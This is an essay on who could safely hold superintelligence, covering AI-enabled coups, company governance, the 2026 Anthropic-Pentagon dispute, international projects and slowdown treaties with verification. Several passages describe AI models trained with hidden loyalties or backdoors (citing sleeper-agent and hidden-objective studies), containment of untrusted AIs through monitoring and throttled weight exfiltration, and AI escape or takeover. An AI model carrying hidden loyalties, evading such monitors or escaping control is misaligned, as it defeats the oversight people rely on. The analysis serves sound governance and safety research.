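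Failing a single test can be enough to make a holder unsafe to trust. If a well-meaning holder has poor security, the capability may be stolen by someone who doesn't share its good intentions. A holder's aims can also change when a president loses an election or a board replaces a chief executive, so limits matter even for a holder everyone likes.

These are rough judgements of the main candidates, based on events up to late 2026:

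| Candidate | Aims | Competence | Security | Limits on its power | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Mission mixed with profit | Strong on AI, untested in a war | Weak against foreign spies | Weak | Whatever the company allows |
| US government | Americans first | Depends on company staff | Best available | Strong while people carry out the orders | Courts and Congress, if they know |
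| US-led coalition | Members first | Slower | More places to attack | Depends on American restraint | Members only |
| Jointly run international project | Broader | Probably slowest | More places to attack | Strong on paper | Better, but most countries have little say |
| Several rival holders | Mixed | Hurried | Only as good as the weakest | Strong while they are evenly matched | Rivals can expose each other |

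### The constitutional chain of command

Aschenbrenner favours the US government mainly because of the limits on its power. In Situational Awareness he writes that superintelligence will at first be the most powerful weapon in the world, and that no "random CEO" should command it. Private companies make parts for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them keep a finished one. He thinks the head of a company with superintelligence could overthrow the government, and that the staff couldn't prevent it by refusing to help, because AI would already be doing most of their work.

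The American military could already kill almost every civilian in the country or seize power. Aschenbrenner credits courts, elections, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders with preventing this. He calls his argument Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted long-established institutions more than newly designed ones. By contrast, he writes, the AI laboratories' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested".

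The nuclear comparison makes the government look safer than it is. A nuclear arsenal is nearly useless for taking over one's own country, since a president can't govern a city by threatening to destroy it. AI could watch citizens, run government departments and patrol the streets, so the existing checks on government would have to restrain leaders facing a temptation to seize power that nuclear weapons never gave them.

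The legal limits on American nuclear weapons are also weak. The president alone can order a launch, and nobody has a legal right to veto it. In Richard Nixon's last days in office in 1974, his defense secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House. He had no clear legal authority to do this, so the instruction could work only if the commanders chose to follow it.

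Secrecy might also let a national project escape oversight. Aschenbrenner notes that Congress and even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials this time. He admits that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks and balances would operate.

### Taking over without human help

An officer can refuse an illegal order only if the person giving it needs officers to carry it out. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Within three hours, legislators had got past the soldiers and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it said the vote had succeeded partly because citizens resisted and the soldiers and police were half-hearted. Robots under the president's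 command would not have held back unless someone had built them to do so.

Aschenbrenner's warning about automated companies therefore also applies to automated armies and civil services. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this objection in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), arguing that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three risk factors.

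The first is AI that is openly loyal to a few people. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with systems that simply obey the person at the top.

The second is hidden loyalty. Someone inside an AI project could train a system to behave normally while secretly serving that person. If the system helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. An army that bought AI from the project might then not know whom its weapons would obey in a crisis.

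The third is exclusive access. During an intelligence explosion, a project's leaders might have the equivalent of millions of expert planners, hackers and weapons designers before anyone else did.

Researchers have already built simple versions of hidden loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour.

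In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a secret goal. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Outside checks may therefore depend on giving inspectors this kind of access, although a superintelligence could hide its loyalties much better than this model did.

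Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, even when the head of the company asks. They also want developers to test AI for hidden loyalties and protect it from tampering by insiders. To prevent exclusive access, developers should share powerful capabilities with several independent groups and tell outsiders what their best systems can do. They say military AI should follow the law, and no small group should control enough of it to take over the country.

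An AI that refuses illegal orders could do what the reluctant soldiers did in Seoul. But it would have to judge when to disobey, and a misaligned AI could misuse that freedom. A narrow rule against helping to seize power would be safer than general permission to disobey. Developers would have to adopt this rule early, because a leader who already has an obedient AI army has little reason to make it less obedient.

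### The companies' own safeguards

OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to be able to stop the company's chief executive. In 2023 the board controlled the company, and its main duty was to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

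This supports Aschenbrenner's low opinion of such structures. But the employees won because OpenAI was worth little without them. If AI did most of the research, a threat to resign would matter much less, and whichever side the AI obeyed might win.

Anthropic designed a different safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it announced in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. However, Anthropic says that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The Trust could therefore restrain a reckless chief executive, but perhaps not one whom the shareholders support.

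No public conflict has yet tested the Trust. It was already in place in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Outsiders can't tell whether the trustees agreed with the change or chose not to oppose it.

Anthropic and OpenAI took a step towards better outside checks in September 2026 by promising to let independent evaluators work inside the companies. METR's work inside Anthropic showed that this can produce useful evidence, but Anthropic's redactions mean everyone else has to trust METR's judgement. The evaluators' access also depends on a voluntary promise, and the White House Accord lets companies choose their own auditors.

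Evaluators who test only for dangerous abilities could miss preparations for a coup. They would also have to find out who can give orders to the strongest systems without leaving a record, and whether those systems treat anyone's orders as special.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government fought over who could limit the military use of AI. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier company to put its models on classified networks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful use". When Anthropic wouldn't agree, Trump and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on 27 February that they would remove the company from the federal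 supply chain.

In March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the company challenged both designations. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one of them as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), her ruling means that the Pentagon may choose another supplier but may not use its other powers to punish a company for refusing its terms and criticising it in public.

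On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The majority said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the law concerned "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law requires before such a designation, which the court considered a harmless error.

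Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

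Aschenbrenner's supporters can argue that an elected government should decide how to defend the country, and that a chief executive was trying to decide for it. But someone planning to seize power would want both of the uses that Anthropic refused, because they make it possible to watch the whole population and use force without soldiers. The Pentagon's demand for a contract without exceptions shows that a government may put heavy pressure on a company that tries to limit it, though it doesn't show that the Pentagon planned either use.

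The courts did restrain the government. The California judge temporarily blocked the designation in late March, about a month after the announcement, and struck it down in August. But even a month could be too long to wait during an intelligence explosion.

The appeals ruling could also make AI that refuses to help with coups harder to sell to the military. The majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude, in the legal sense, by training it to refuse certain tasks. A company that trained a military AI to refuse to help with a coup might face the same accusation. Training the AI to refuse only illegal orders would be compatible with "all lawful use", but in a crisis the president's lawyers would probably say the orders were legal.

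### One Western project or several

If no single holder passes all the tests, several holders might at least restrain each other. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson compare a merged project like Aschenbrenner's with several competing ones and tentatively conclude that merging would do more harm than good, because it would put too much power in one place.

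Rival laboratories have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's misconduct, so a hidden loyalty would be harder to detect in a single project. Competition also makes companies sell their best models, while a monopoly could keep its best models to itself, leaving everyone else much weaker. A merged project would probably have close ties to the president, who would then have one organisation to control instead of several.

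Hadshar and Davidson suggest ways to make a single project safer, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models, or banning it from lobbying and investing in the media. But they ask what would make the project obey its rules once it had enormous power. A monopoly can ignore a rule and survive, unlike a company that ignores its competitors, which may go out of business.

Merging would reduce competition between Western laboratories, but regulation could also reduce it somewhat. China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal American models. A government project would have better security, but it would also be a more attractive target, and spies might attack it earlier. Hadshar and Davidson are unsure how these effects balance out, and they think it is a mistake to be very confident that merging would be good.

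Spreading decisive capability across more projects protects better against abuse of power than against accidents. Suppose each project has a 10% chance of trying to seize power, and a lone project would succeed if it tried. With four projects, an attempt is more likely, but if the others stop 80% of attempts, the chance that anyone succeeds falls to about 8%. Four projects are safer than one only if the others stop more than roughly three-quarters of attempts.

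Suppose each project also has a 5% chance of losing control of its AI. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of the four loses control is about 19%. Rival projects might help contain an escaped AI, but competition would give all four less time to be careful. So the more someone fears misaligned AI relative to dictatorship, the more reason they have to prefer one project to several.

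Several American companies could restrain each other while the United States kept its lead over other countries. Equally strong countries could also restrain each other, but none would then have decisive capability, so they would have to end the danger by agreement.

### Sharing control between countries

Aschenbrenner hopes allies would act as checks on the United States, as Britain was supposed to under the Quebec Agreement. But in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets with any country, including Britain. In January 1948 Britain gave up its right to veto American use of the bomb. The United States no longer needed much British help, so Britain had little to bargain with. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

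*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts, found that no coordinated democratic AI coalition existed by May 2026.

William MacAskill has proposed a version that relies less on promises. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he models it on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Intelsat began in 1964 under an interim agreement that gave the United States about 61% of the votes. The United States accepted a much smaller share under the permanent agreement that replaced it in 1973.

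"Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to build the AI. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone. The biggest decisions, such as what goals the AI should have and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders, so any four founders could block them.

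Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all nine founding countries could shut down any of them with a kill switch. The project would also encrypt the model weights and split them between the founders, so that nobody could unlock them without six founders' agreement. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once AGI exists.

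This gives the allies far more power than Britain had in 1946, but it doesn't fully protect them. Once the weights are unlocked to run the AI, the host country might seize a working copy. It might also disable the kill switches. And because each of the nine founding governments has a switch, a hostile power that wants to stop the project could bribe or threaten any one of them.

MacAskill tentatively considers this the best feasible option. He thinks it would carry less risk of dictatorship than an American project and be more practical than one run by the United Nations. But he worries that it could be slow and badly run, or still concentrate too much power. He would make the arrangement temporary and replace it with a permanent one by 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever came first.

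Another proposal, in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), would give more countries a say before anyone took control. Once AI reached agreed thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other governments to draft treaties. That would be very quick compared with the 1945 conference that completed the United Nations Charter, which took two months even though the great powers had already prepared a draft.

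### The view from China and the rest of the world

Chinese leaders may see little difference between a coalition of democracies that restricts China's access to chips while promising to be generous after winning and any other attempt at domination. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China opposed "exclusive groups" that keep other countries from developing AI. In 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

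China's government would face even fewer limits and outside checks. It abolished presidential term limits in 2018, and no Chinese court can overrule the Communist Party's leaders. This is a good reason not to want China to win the race, but it doesn't give China a reason to trust the United States.

A new American president can also abandon a predecessor's promises. In 2018 Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran, even though international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. A Chinese government that gave up its superintelligence project in return for security would have to trust every later American president too.

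Other countries have seen what can happen after a weaker state gives up its weapons. Ukraine gave up the nuclear arsenal on its territory after receiving security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain in 1994, and Russia invaded it twenty years later. Libya abandoned its nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its dictator, Muammar Gaddafi.

Many countries have little part even in current discussions of AI governance. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body found that 118 countries belonged to none of the seven international initiatives it examined. The nine founding countries of MacAskill's project have about 9% of the world's population. He admits that the membership is unjust to most of the rest, and would offer countries that stop training frontier models cheap access to AI, a promise not to use it to violate their sovereignty, and shares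 in the project.

Some might still refuse. India never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it objected to permanent rules that let five countries keep their weapons. In 1998, soon after India's nuclear tests, its senior diplomat Jaswant Singh described the system as "nuclear apartheid".

Even the safeguards that American companies defend may not protect foreigners. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, a limit that doesn't cover the other 96% of the world's population.

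### The people keenest to race

Fear that someone else will gain power can lead people to seek it themselves. OpenAI's founders wanted to keep Google from controlling AGI. But in 2017 two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Elon Musk that the structure he wanted could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They added that he had said he didn't want such control but had negotiated as if he did.

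Even if everyone has good intentions, the most eager developer is likely to be one that underestimates the danger. Suppose launching a superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and ten developers estimate that risk independently, with a typical error of ten percentage points. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 5%. If each developer launches when it thinks the risk is low enough, the one that goes first will usually be far too optimistic. Bostrom and two colleagues called this kind of problem the "unilateralist's curse".

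Ambition could have a similar effect. If one in ten possible leaders would abuse decisive capability, but those leaders are three times as likely to enter the race and win it, there is a 25% chance that the winner is one of them. Competition also rewards skimping on safety, as in the Armstrong model.

Supporters of racing may have other reasons to favour speed. Fortune (2025) reported that Aschenbrenner used the success of his essay to launch a hedge fund, which by then managed more than $1.5 billion. This financial stake makes his enthusiasm weaker evidence for his arguments, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

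Willingness to give up money or power is better evidence of trustworthiness. Anthropic risked its Pentagon business to keep its two limits, which counts in its favour. Amodei has also written that AI companies, among others, might misuse powerful AI to seize control. But turning down a contract is much easier than giving up the power to overrule every government.

A racer could promise in advance to hand over its superintelligence to someone more suitable, but once it had decisive capability, nobody could make it keep that promise. After the Second World War, General Groves's army project had to transfer the atomic bomb programme to a civilian commission on 1 January 1947, but Groves answered to a president and a Congress that could make him do it.

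## Whether an agreed slowdown would carry less risk

Under a verified slowdown, states would restrain each other by agreement, so the world would not have to trust a single winner with the power to overrule everyone else. But the dangerous period would last longer, so the agreement would lower the total risk only if it reduced the risk in each year by enough to offset the extra years.

The survival formula gives a rough idea of how far an agreement would have to cut the yearly risk. Suppose a race would produce superintelligence in four years, with a yearly risk of 3% until then and a transition risk of 30%. A slowdown would take 14 years but lower the transition risk to 10%. If both led to a perfectly safe endpoint, the race would give the world a 62% chance of survival. The slowdown would give it 78% if the agreement also cut the yearly risk to 1%, but only 59% if the yearly risk stayed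 at 3%. The slowdown would break even with the race at a yearly risk of just over 2.6%. With these numbers, an agreement that restrained only the careful developers could lower the chance of survival, even if they used the extra time well.

### The deal in Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026, is probably the most detailed proposal for such an agreement. In its story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries pursue their own interests and try to thwart America when they have a reason to.

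China accepts the deal partly because it shares American fears about AI and partly because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, and nearly all of them are in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of the two. These companies may sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both sides check where the chips go.

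The governments then look for the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and sales records help to trace the rest. This would find 98.5% of the chips, by the plan's estimate. The chips go to jointly audited data centres, where monitoring equipment shows each side what the other is doing. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first equipment would cost single-digit billions of dollars and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

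Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training models instead of giving way to a single project, and each country regulates its own companies. Both governments set the same limit on the models' capabilities and raise it together, and people everywhere can use the results. Other countries get data centres, access to the AI and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules, but Alexander admits that they have no real vote.

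Companies also have to publish their research, which makes it harder for one of them to hide a dangerous breakthrough or for a government to train secret loyalties into a model. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* says that with this openness "we could learn what's scary and stop doing that."

Openness also helps cheaters, because a hidden project can read about every new discovery. Plan A is therefore designed so that most progress comes from extra computing power, which inspectors can count, and as little as possible from better algorithms, which anyone can copy. When companies improve their algorithms, regulators steer them towards improvements that are hard to transfer, such as software built around a particular chip.

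### How Plan A deals with cheating

The AI Futures Project calculates that if China hid the missing 1.5% of chips and used them to train the most dangerous AI it could, an intelligence explosion would still take more than a decade. The hidden chips would also matter less as the declared stock grew. If declared computing power doubled every year, a hidden stock equal to 1.5% of it today would equal less than 0.05% of it after five years. In one branch of the scenario, a secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029.

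A government could also cheat openly by throwing out the inspectors and using its declared chips to race. To discourage this, Plan A puts each side's newest computers where the other side can reach them, so a country that broke the deal could quickly lose the advantage it hoped to gain. This resembles the mutual vulnerability that supporters of MAIM want.

The calculation about hidden projects is one of the plan's least certain parts, and members of the team disagreed about it. A much better algorithm could make it wrong. If someone found a method that needed a thousandth of the usual computing power, 500,000 hidden chips would be as useful as 500 million are today. The lawful projects could use the same method, but that would not stop a hidden project from building something uncontrollable.

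### Why superintelligence waits until 2040

In the story, progress speeds up again in the early 2030s under joint monitoring. In the mid-2030s both countries pause once AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and put billions of copies to work on alignment.

In case these AIs are untrustworthy, the plan keeps them in guarded data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying the weights out would take decades. Copying ten terabytes of weights at ten kilobytes a second, for example, would take about 32 years. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do and report suspicious behaviour to people. Alexander doesn't think any of this would contain a superintelligence, so the plan calls for solving alignment before building one.

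Once people are very sure they have aligned the AIs, perhaps around 2040, they give those AIs the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, while human governments keep control of ordinary policy. This would create a singleton by agreement, and possibly a stable endpoint without anyone having to win a race. The handover would be very hard to undo, so the countries would need to be right about alignment first.

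Alexander writes that the 2040 date was chosen for the story, and that people should wait until 2100 if the trusted AIs ask for that long. But he sees several dangers in waiting before the handover. Arms agreements tend to break down. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. A hidden project would have more time to succeed. Chips and algorithms would keep improving until people could train a dangerous AI on ordinary university equipment. The world would also remain exposed to other risks, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

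### Objections to Plan A

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that nobody can test a policy by assuming the political change it depends on. He cites the plan's own estimates of only a 3–15% chance that it happens and a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

The first figure is a good reason not to rely on Plan A, but it doesn't show that governments would be wrong to adopt it. Alexander replies that big political changes happen in crises, so it helps to have a plan ready.

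The second figure matters more to whether the slowdown would be safer than a race. Suppose the deal in the earlier example has a 48% chance of collapsing after seven years. By then everyone has better AI and more chips, so the resumed race takes only a year. The yearly risk returns to 3%, and the hurry raises the transition risk to 40%. The chance of survival falls from 78% to about 67%, still higher than the 62% for racing now. Racing now would be safer only if the resumed race carried a transition risk above about 50%.

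Uneven growth could help cause such a collapse, even if neither side cheats on AI. Tom Davidson's work on how one country might outgrow the rest applies here. Alexander gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. If they started out equal, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years. Plan A confines AI-driven growth to special zones that all the parties monitor. The agreement therefore has to cover factories and laboratories as well as data centres, which would make it much more intrusive than a deal about chips.

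A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to ban researchers from sharing insights, because a sufficiently good algorithm might make the chip controls useless. Someone defending the plan replied that such bans would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety cases, though they might be worth it if governments were willing and could limit the harm. Another participant pointed out that if only Washington and Beijing knew the algorithm, each could secretly run its own superintelligence. Keeping research between the two governments might therefore make them trust each other less, even though publishing it spreads dangerous methods.

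People also have to interpret the evidence. If chips are missing, an official must decide whether the explanation is an accounting error or a hidden project, and a government that wants to leave the agreement can treat any error as cheating.

### MIRI's longer halt

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also starts with a coalition led by the United States and China. But its agreement would stop dangerous progress instead of managing it, while leaving people free to use current AI. The agreement would limit the size of training runs, track chips and check how people use them. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect.

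The training limits are caps on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A thousand H100 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, perform about 10²⁴ operations in a month. Inspectors who know how many chips a site has and how long they ran can calculate the most training that could have been done there. Research is harder to check because people can discuss ideas without using chips.

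The AI Futures Project includes a long halt, Plan S, as an alternative, and one reply to its announcement said this "might even be better than Plan A". Some commenters wanted the halt to last more than 25 years, hoping that people could use the time to raise human intelligence and that smarter people would be better at deciding whether to build superintelligence. The reply was that intelligence enhancement would take generations to reach most people, and that a few much smarter people might race faster.

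A halt would give a hidden project less to copy, but any hidden project would matter more. A secret group with 100,000 chips would be far behind the lawful projects in Plan A, which have enormous data centres and advanced AI. Under a halt, the same group might have the most powerful AI in the world by 2040. MIRI's draft would therefore need better detection than Plan A, for longer. MIRI considers the draft technically sufficient if countries adopted it immediately, but expects progress in AI to weaken it, so delay would make it harder to enforce.

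### The case that treaties would break down

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty fanciful. He argues that governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign one would also realise that falling a few months behind might mean staying behind for good. Each would be tempted to break the treaty and would fear that another was about to.

He contrasts this with nuclear arms control in the 1980s. Each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so a country that secretly built a few hundred more would have gained very little. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons would be much less stable, because the first country to rebuild a few could threaten everyone. He thinks an AI treaty would be unstable in the same way.

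A country that breaks the agreement gains more the longer the others take to notice. If two countries have equally good AI and inspectors discover a violation after a week, the violator has a one-week head start. That is unlikely to matter if an intelligence explosion takes a year, but might be decisive if the explosion takes a month. Inspections can therefore make a treaty more stable, but they have to be fastest when AI is most advanced.

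This is a problem for Plan A, which pauses for years at a level where AI could help a cheat reach superintelligence quickly. A pause at today's level would give more warning of a breakout, but the AI available for alignment research would be less useful. Plan A would let the victim disable the cheat's data centres instead of trying to catch up. That could work if the victim is willing to attack and the cheat hasn't already copied its models elsewhere.

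The argument against treaties also counts against racing. If a lead of a few months is decisive, rivals have the same reason to attack a leading project as to break a treaty. Under a treaty, inspectors could at least show each side that the other wasn't about to win.

### What inspectors could see

Katzke and Futerman think countries could tell a superintelligence project apart from civilian AI, which would let a treaty ban one and permit the other. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), computing power is a good thing to monitor because, unlike data and algorithms, it requires large physical sites that others can detect, restrict and measure. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare.

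Inspectors who found a data centre would still need to see inside it, because automated research can look like ordinary customer use from outside. Katzke and Futerman's claim is therefore plausible for a huge new project, but weaker for a company that quietly moves its existing chips from customers to research.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper, proposes checks that countries could add quickly to existing data centres. Other proposals include security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. Auditors could rerun a random sample of the recorded work to see whether it matches the description. If they reran one job in a hundred and a cheat had disguised 500 forbidden jobs, they would have less than a 1% chance of missing them all. But engineers haven't yet built many of these tools or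 tested them against a determined cheat, and Alexander thinks the ones Plan A needs would take one or two years to prepare.

Arms control has worked with similar checks. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors beside an American one, to monitor what left. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. By contrast, the 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after signing it. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* cites another precedent, Project Vela, a US programme to develop ways to detect nuclear tests. It began in 1959, four years before the first test-ban treaty.

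Measuring capability is harder than counting chips. OpenAI recently published figures for how well its base models predict text, and proposed using them as a shared measure for slowing down. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz welcomes the figures but notes that they cover only the first stage of training. They show little improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. A treaty that limited only this number would have missed most of the progress OpenAI made in the almost three years between those models.

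### Slowing down without a treaty

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. According to IFP, an American think tank, they asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The letter is unusual because the signers want a way to slow their own work. Building that capacity wouldn't commit anyone to using it.

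Some proposals would start with American companies. In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options, beginning with a temporary ban on making frontier models more capable. The government could enforce the ban by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes an easier first step. Companies would regularly report how much of their computing power goes to customers, safety work and making AI more capable, and independent auditors would check the reports. Lifland argues that nearly every slowdown short of switching off the chips needs such reports, even one that only delays the use of new models inside a company. Otherwise a company could do the forbidden work on chips nobody was monitoring.

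Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, add a limit. They give an example of what a company might report before and after shifting its computing power:

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that screen what models do | 4% | 11% |
| Research to make AI more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
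| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to arrange something that lasts, such as Plan A or Plan S.

A cap on the share of computing power that American companies use to make AI more capable might reduce their lead over China less than expected. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. If American companies cut that share from 64% to 15% while Chinese companies stayed at 64%, the United States would still have nearly four times as much computing power as China for that work.

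Chinese companies also rely on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that the cap would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. This makes the modest pacing that Amodei called for in September easier to defend without a treaty, but it offers little support for a unilateral pause until 2040, since China would have years to catch up on its own.

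### The talks between Washington and Beijing

At a summit in late September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. The channel might cover incidents such as an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship could support.

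The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described wider aims in November. He said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This exchange would be useful practice for a slowdown, but it wouldn't require either country to delay anything. IFP has recommended going further by using the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

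Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The same day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to work together on safety. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but neither side announced a major breakthrough.

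The leaders did agree that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said this had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. So by late November the two governments were discussing accidents and the military use of AI, but had announced no limit on how fast either would develop it.

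### What waiting costs

A slowdown that leaves chip factories running also adds computing power that could later drive a sudden advance, one of the dangers Bostrom saw in badly made pauses. Suppose a company keeps to Larsen and Dean's 15% cap for a year while its total computing power doubles. If it then went back to 64%, it would have more than eight times as much computing power for making AI more capable as it had when the cap began. The problem is larger under Plan A, which deliberately relies on more chips. One commenter on the plan's announcement preferred to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve slowly, which he thought might gain 15 to 30 years.

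A slowdown would also delay any benefits of superintelligence. At today's rate of about 170,000 deaths a day, around 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay. Nobody knows how many of them superintelligence would have saved. Some would have died before new treatments reached them even if there had been no delay.

Supporters of Plan A expect its delay to do much less harm, because AIs as capable as the best human scientists would be working years before 2040. Alexander imagines them curing cancer by 2035. MIRI's halt would let people keep the AI they already have but wouldn't provide these more capable AIs, so a sick person who might live under Plan A could die before the halt ends.
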